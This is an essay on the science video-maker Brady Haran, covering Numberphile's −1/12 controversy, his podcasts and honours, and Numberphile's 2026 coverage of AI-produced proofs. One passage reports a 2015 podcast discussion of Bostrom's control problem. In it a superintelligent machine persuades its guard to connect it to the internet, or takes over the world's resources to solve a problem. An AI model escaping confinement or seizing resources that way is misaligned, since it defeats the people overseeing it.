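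Some of the critics half agreed. In Plus, David Berman and Marianne Freiberger called the argument a trick, but thought its makers deserved congratulations for getting the world to talk about zeta functions. They also explained that physicists care because a similar series appears in calculations of the Casimir effect, a small force between two metal plates in a vacuum. Replacing the infinite sum with the zeta function's value gives the force that experimenters measure. Polster and Ross decided that the video had perhaps done some good, "though it makes us uncomfortable to say so". The Berkeley mathematician Edward Frenkel, who later made his own Numberphile video on the subject, was warmer about it. He made what seems the best suggestion, telling them that the term "regularised sum" would make the whole debate clearer.

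Haran's reply to the complaints, *This blog probably won't help*, is mostly a page of links and does not argue the mathematics. He recommends Padilla's article above the rest and tells readers who are still angry "that's okay". He describes the video as showing "how some physicists deal with" the sum, which is more modest than its title, "ASTOUNDING: 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + ... = -1/12". He also points out that he had uploaded a longer companion video at the same time. Shao remembered the companion video as a response to the complaints, which suggests that it was easy to miss.

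Padilla returned to the subject ten years later in *Smoothed asymptotics* (Padilla and Smith, 2024), which builds on a method of the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao fades the terms out gradually instead of cutting the series off at some number N. If the weight on each number n is e^(−n/N), the total for N = 10 is about 99.917, or 100 minus 1/12. For N = 100 it is about 9,999.917, or 10,000 minus 1/12. Fading the terms in a different way changes the large part of the total but not the −1/12.

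Padilla and Smith then looked for weights that make the large part vanish. With one choice, e^(−n/N) cos(n/N), the total approaches −1/12 as N grows. The weighted total of a series of positive numbers can be negative because the cosine makes some of the weights negative. Their main result is that weights of this kind are closely connected to those that, in a certain class of calculations, preserve gauge invariance, a symmetry that theories of particle forces must respect.

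On 15 February 2024, Haran released a Numberphile film about this work, *Does -1/12 Protect Us From Infinity?*, and another, *The Return of -1/12*, with Tony Feng of Berkeley. Feng had not known about the earlier videos when he and Haran filmed it. The new research gives Padilla a stronger reason to think that −1/12 matters in physics, but the whole numbers still do not add up to −1/12 in the sense that most viewers of the 2014 film would have understood.

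### Views, surveys and learning

Haran's films had 82.2 million views by January 2013, according to Nerlich, and 155 million by early 2014, according to Moriarty. By July 2025 they had 1.4 billion. The average per film rose from about 55,000 views in 2013 to about 290,000 in 2025, partly because people keep watching the old films.

One person can account for many views, though. Hauxwell told Haran that she accounted for at least a thousand of his. In a press release reprinted as *YouTube chemistry sensations share formula for success* (2011), the university described the 15 million views of Periodic Videos as "a global audience of more than 15 million". Views also depend heavily on the subject. Poliakoff showed his Gresham audience that a film of a cheeseburger in hydrochloric acid got five million hits in 21 days. One on the chemistry of tea got about 124,000 in three days.

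The physicists' own figures show something similar. By July 2013 Sixty Symbols had 21.2 million views for 212 films, an average of 100,000 each. In its first physics case study, the University of Nottingham singled out films on its researchers' results. "Atomic Switch", about Moriarty's work, had just under 50,000 views, and "Spiral Galaxies", about Merrifield's, had 52,000. A few very popular films may have raised the average, but viewers seem to have come more for physics in general than for the department's research. Still, 50,000 views is a lot for a film about an experiment on silicon atoms.

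In a 2011 article for Nature Chemistry, Haran and Poliakoff discussed how to measure the effect of their work. Mollett (2011), in *Taking a leaf out of Poliakoff's book*, reported that they had found this unexpectedly difficult. They could say that the channel kept 90 per cent of its subscribers and had more of them than Chelsea Football Club's, but subscribers count even if they never watch again. The team's own blog post, The Periodic Table of Videos' *A paper in Nature Chemistry* (2011), called such measurement "a rather inexact science". In a comment on the post, a Wyoming firefighter who deals with hazardous materials wrote that he used the videos to learn and teach about chemicals, and that there was probably no way to track such uses.

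In May 2011 the journal Science published their essay on the series as the winner of a prize for online teaching resources. The prize was an odd fit for Haran, who does not call his films education. The University of Nottingham said in its announcement that many other winners came from formal education or public outreach, whereas the makers of this series were professionals "communicating science as a hobby".

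The physicists wanted firmer evidence, so their department commissioned an evaluation of Sixty Symbols from the management consultants O'Herlihy & Co, who finished it in 2013. Among the first-year undergraduates they surveyed, 74% said the videos had significantly raised their interest in physics before university, and 77% said the videos had raised their understanding.

The university's summary does not give the number of students surveyed. If there were 50, chance alone could move the 74% by about 12 percentage points either way. The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the consultants asked people who had already chosen a degree. They therefore missed students who watched the films, lost interest in physics and studied something else. Respondents also had to remember what they had felt and understood at school, and people who enjoy a video easily overestimate what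 they learned from it. The department had an interest in the result too, since it used the figures in its impact case study. The survey is decent evidence that many physics students had liked the films, but it cannot show how many would have studied physics anyway.

Teachers have also used the films. One at a sixth-form college in Basingstoke wrote that about 130 A-level physics students there had greatly enjoyed them. In *Analysis of over 1600 chemistry YouTube channels from 2005 to 2023*, Gardner, Bezati and colleagues (2024) collected public data on 1,619 chemistry channels. Such data can show what people publish and watch, but not what they understand afterwards.

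To find that out, researchers would have to test viewers before and after a film, and again some weeks later, and compare them with people who had spent the same time on a textbook. The results might well differ from film to film. Shao's student noticed that the −1/12 video clashed with the course and had a lecturer to ask, unlike most of the million or so others who had watched it by then.

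## What has he done since 2014, and how has it been recognised?

In January 2014, the month of the −1/12 video, Haran started the podcast Hello Internet with CGP Grey, who also makes educational videos on YouTube. In a typical episode, they talk for about two hours about films, gadgets, plane crashes, flags and their lives as YouTubers, usually starting with listeners' comments on the previous episode. The show reached number one on the iTunes podcast charts in Britain, the United States, Germany, Canada and Australia, and The Guardian included it in its 50 best podcasts of 2016.

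On the show, Haran also began using "freebooting", an old word for piracy, as a name for copying somebody's video and posting it elsewhere without permission. By 2015, journalists writing about stolen videos on Facebook were crediting him with this use.

Hello Internet's listeners chose a flag for the show by postal vote, ranking five designs in order of preference. Under this system, the alternative vote, the counters eliminate the least popular design and pass its votes to those voters' next choices, until one design has a majority. Before the count, at the end of *H.I. #52*, an episode from November 2015, Grey tells Haran to get his hands off the votes, but Haran has already pulled three from the top of the pile and found that they back three different flags. The Nail & Gear won. Years later Haran took a Nail & Gear flag up Ben Nevis, signed it and sold it to raise money for a muscular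 dystrophy charity.

The most recent episode of Hello Internet came out on 28 February 2020. That May, Haran wrote on Reddit that he and Grey were having a "HI-atus", which has not ended. Haran still lists the show on his website as one of the podcasts he co-hosts.

On Numberphile and Sixty Symbols, viewers hear Haran but seldom see him, and he asks what he thinks they would want to know. On Hello Internet he had no expert to question, and listeners came partly for his own opinions. In the November 2015 episode he talks about collecting Liberian stamps and admits that an iPad Pro tempts him largely because of the word "Pro". He also defends Liberia's county flags, which people on Reddit had been calling the worst in the world, because he thinks flags would be dull without a few crazy ones. A mistake about flags does little harm, since no scientist's reputation depends on it and Grey will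 tell him if he is wrong.

### The later podcasts

Haran started The Unmade Podcast in August 2017 with his close friend Tim Hein. They pitch each other ideas for podcasts that they will never make, though in some special episodes they try to make one. By 2026 they had reached episode 181, in which Haran described an aerobatic flight he had received as a surprise birthday present. Patreon supporters could watch the whole flight from several cameras, with cockpit sound.

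The Numberphile Podcast, which began in November 2018, is closer to his films. Haran hosts it alone and talks to mathematicians at length about their lives and careers, whereas a Numberphile film usually covers one piece of mathematics. Episodes listed by Numberphile include James Maynard on winning the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Ed Copeland in "An A-Class Reject". In August 2025 Haran was the guest himself and talked about Numberphile, and in March 2026 he interviewed a meteorologist.

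In 2023 he helped to launch Younglings, a podcast for new parents. Runway 23 followed in 2026 and covers planes, pilots and crashes. He hosts it with an old friend known as Hoffers, a commercial pilot with more than 15,000 hours of flying. Haran plans to ask him "all my amateur questions" about flying, so he is again a layman questioning an expert, this time on a subject that has long fascinated him. He expects Patreon support to be a key factor in whether the show lasts. Hello Internet also carried advertisements, which in the November 2015 episode were for office software, audiobooks and a web hosting company.

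### Haran on superintelligence

That episode also contains nearly an hour on AI, a subject the two had been putting off for months. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had convinced Grey that AI might threaten human existence as seriously as an asteroid could. He had previously thought technology would bring "nothing but sunshine and rainbows". Haran had not read the book. A machine transcript of the episode does not name the speakers, but the two are usually easy to tell apart.

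As Grey told it, the argument starts from the assumption that people can build a machine with general intelligence, able to do things its makers did not expect. If the machine becomes much smarter than its makers, they may be unable to control it. Bostrom calls this the control problem.

Haran began much as he does with a scientist, by asking for the one or two points that had scared Grey most. He then asked whether a clever machine would also need something like a will to do harm, since people who seize power want it. Grey replied that germs behave as if they wanted to multiply, although they want nothing. He also described a computer that takes over all the world's resources to solve one mathematical problem. Haran restated this in his own words, saying that what looks like a desire may only be an instruction somebody gave the machine.

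Then Haran began to disagree. Grey asked him to imagine sitting in front of a computer that contained such an intelligence, with the job of never connecting it to the internet. Haran thought he could resist if it tried to persuade him. He conceded that he might not stand a chance against something like a god, but argued that plenty of people are smarter than he is and can't get him to do whatever they like. Grey answered that Haran would only have to give in once. Even a small daily risk supports Grey's point, since a guard with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in on any one day would more likely than not do so within two years.

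Haran then suggested switching off the internet, "a bit of a nuclear option", or the electricity. Grey thought a month without electricity would kill at least a billion people.

They also disagreed about consciousness. Grey worried that keeping a very intelligent machine locked up to answer questions would be slavery. Haran found the idea interesting but silly, because nothing had persuaded him that a computer could become conscious. He said search engines had become much better at understanding questions without seeming any closer to consciousness. He found it harder to answer when Grey asked about an exact software copy of a human brain. If a copy of his own brain were switched on, Haran said, either it would be conscious or he would have to claim that there was something magical in him. He did not think that a strong argument, and he admitted that he had no proof of anything in people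 that software could not reproduce. Grey suggested in his defence that consciousness might depend on some property of biology rather than on magic.

Haran then seems to have said that the only solution was not to build the machine, and that humans would never accept that solution because this was "the Mount Everest of computers". One of them, presumably Haran, also mentioned Computerphile's film on Asimov's laws of robotics, which had come out the week before. Haran told Grey that "everything you say makes sense" and that the problem, if it arose, would probably arise soon. But he was clearly less worried than Grey, and he asked for "the gory details" of how humanity would end. These were spontaneous remarks about a book he had not read, so they are better evidence of his instincts in 2015 than of his views now.

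### Numberphile and the AI proofs of 2026

Nearly eleven years later, AI became news on Numberphile. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explained that it can.

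Ten days later Haran released a film with Antonio Padilla called "Navier-Stokes is cracked by AI". By then there was a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish, and that researchers there then finished the work with a single prompt. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* takes its title from a warning Buckmaster claims he received when he met OpenAI employees on 6 September.

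OpenAI gave a different account, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company said it had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, started work on 1 September, and only later realised that the rumours concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. Both sides agree that rumours reached OpenAI, but they disagree about whether the company learned how the two men had approached the problem or only that somebody had succeeded. Even news of the success would have been useful, because OpenAI would have known that the problem was worth attempting.

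Haran released "The Buckmaster Interview" on 29 September. The next day, the mathematician Richard Elwes called it "excellent" and praised Numberphile's output on the whole "debacle" (Elwes, 2026), though he is not a neutral reviewer, since he appears in Numberphile films himself. On his blog, Haran introduces Buckmaster as someone "considered by some to be a victim (and hero)" of the affair, which reports an opinion without quite endorsing it. Haran also wrote that he had "not been successful getting an interview with OpenAI yet!" OpenAI is the company that Buckmaster accuses, and Haran did not say whether it had refused or simply not replied.

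On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results. Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine* cites a New York Times report that puts the number of problems at 377. Haran released a podcast with the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, "The Strip Mining of Mathematical Proofs", on 14 October, and a film about AI with another Fields medallist, Terence Tao, "No More Heroes", the next day. Duminil-Copin had also been on the podcast in January, in "The Storm is Coming". The day before the Buckmaster film, Haran had released a podcast with Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. On 2 November he released one with the mathematician Daniel Litt, "Learning to Live with AI", and a week later another with Tao, "Meat Pies and Math Essentials".

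Haran probably took the titles that sound gloomy from what his guests said, so his blog is better evidence of what he thinks. He wrote there that the "sudden deluge" of proofs had shocked the world of mathematics, and that OpenAI had "dumped" the October results. He called the Navier–Stokes result an "apparent cracking", which is more cautious than the title of his film. The word "dumped" hints at disapproval, but he does not say whether he thinks AI will be good or bad for mathematics. He introduces Tao as "the world's greatest living mathematician", in quotation marks, and notes that Tao does not use the title and that it is impossible to define.

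Half of the twelve films and podcasts Numberphile released between 18 September and 12 November are labelled "AI", compared with none of the previous six, which go back to early August. Haran had covered breaking news before, such as a new largest known prime number in October 2024, but not for weeks at a time. This was the closest Numberphile had come to his old job as a newspaper reporter, except that he could now let the people affected talk for as long as they liked.

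The AI proofs also make it harder to find somebody who can explain the mathematics. Haran's method depends on a guest who understands a result and will answer his questions about it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians need both proofs that a computer can check and proofs that people can understand. They doubted whether OpenAI's computer-checked proof and manuscript had yet given mathematicians much understanding. Padilla, Haran's guest on Navier–Stokes, had to explain a proof that no person had written.

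All these interviews came out before 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes the formal proof as 17 million lines of code. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Numberphile's viewers may remember from the argument over −1/12.

### Honours

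Haran's first awards were for television. The BBC gave him a silver Ruby award in 2004, a gold in 2005 for the best audience-generated content, and another silver in 2007 for *Alexandra Road*.

In 2016 the Institute of Physics gave its Kelvin Medal jointly to Haran, Michael Merrifield and Philip Moriarty for Sixty Symbols. The medal recognises the importance of promoting public awareness of physics, according to a profile of Haran by the Simons Foundation, an American funder of research. The University of Nottingham made Haran an honorary Doctor of Letters the same year, presumably for the films he had made with its scientists. In 2021 he received the Medal of the Order of Australia for service to broadcast and online media.

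Haran received the 2024 Christopher Zeeman Medal for Numberphile. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications and the London Mathematical Society award the medal together. According to the London Mathematical Society's *Watch Brady Haran's 2024 Zeeman Lecture*, they created it for "mathematicians involved in promoting mathematics to the public". Haran is not a mathematician, and he wrote that he felt "a healthy amount of imposter syndrome". He wrote that the award recognised Numberphile as a whole, "a very large collaboration of talented people", and he used the occasion to list everyone who had starred in it since 2011.

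The citation, in the London Mathematical Society's *Brady Haran wins the 2024 Christopher Zeeman Medal*, praises the films because they "do not avoid getting stuck into the mathematical detail". Moriarty's complaint about Sixty Symbols was nearly the opposite, but it is hard to make films about mathematics without equations. The citation also credits Numberphile with inspiring many young viewers to pursue a career in mathematics, which is plausible, though the societies give no figures.

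Haran received the medal at the Royal Society in London on 7 May 2025 and gave a lecture about objects, most of them from the Society's archives. *Brady Haran's Treasure Trove*, a review from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, describes how Keith Moore, the librarian who often appears in Objectivity, carried the objects through the audience while Haran talked. They included a first edition of Newton's *Principia* and Newton's death mask. Haran rated the signatures in the book that Fellows sign on election, giving Newton's eight out of ten and Joseph Priestley's nine. He also brought an empty whiskey bottle from a ceremony in Moscow for the discovery of tennessine, element 117. James Maynard, who was in the audience, had brought his Fields Medal because the Royal Society does not own one.

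In early 2025 the International Astronomical Union approved the name Bradyharan for asteroid 46925. The Catalina Sky Survey, which discovered the asteroid in 1998, had proposed the name in recognition of Haran's science videos. The asteroid is about 16 kilometres across and orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter every 4.2 years. Its path takes it above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit, so people in both hemispheres can see it at different times. The astronomers chose it partly for that reason, since Haran was born in Australia and lives in England. They also wanted an asteroid that his viewers could find with a small telescope. Haran has said he may reward anyone who sends him a picture of it.
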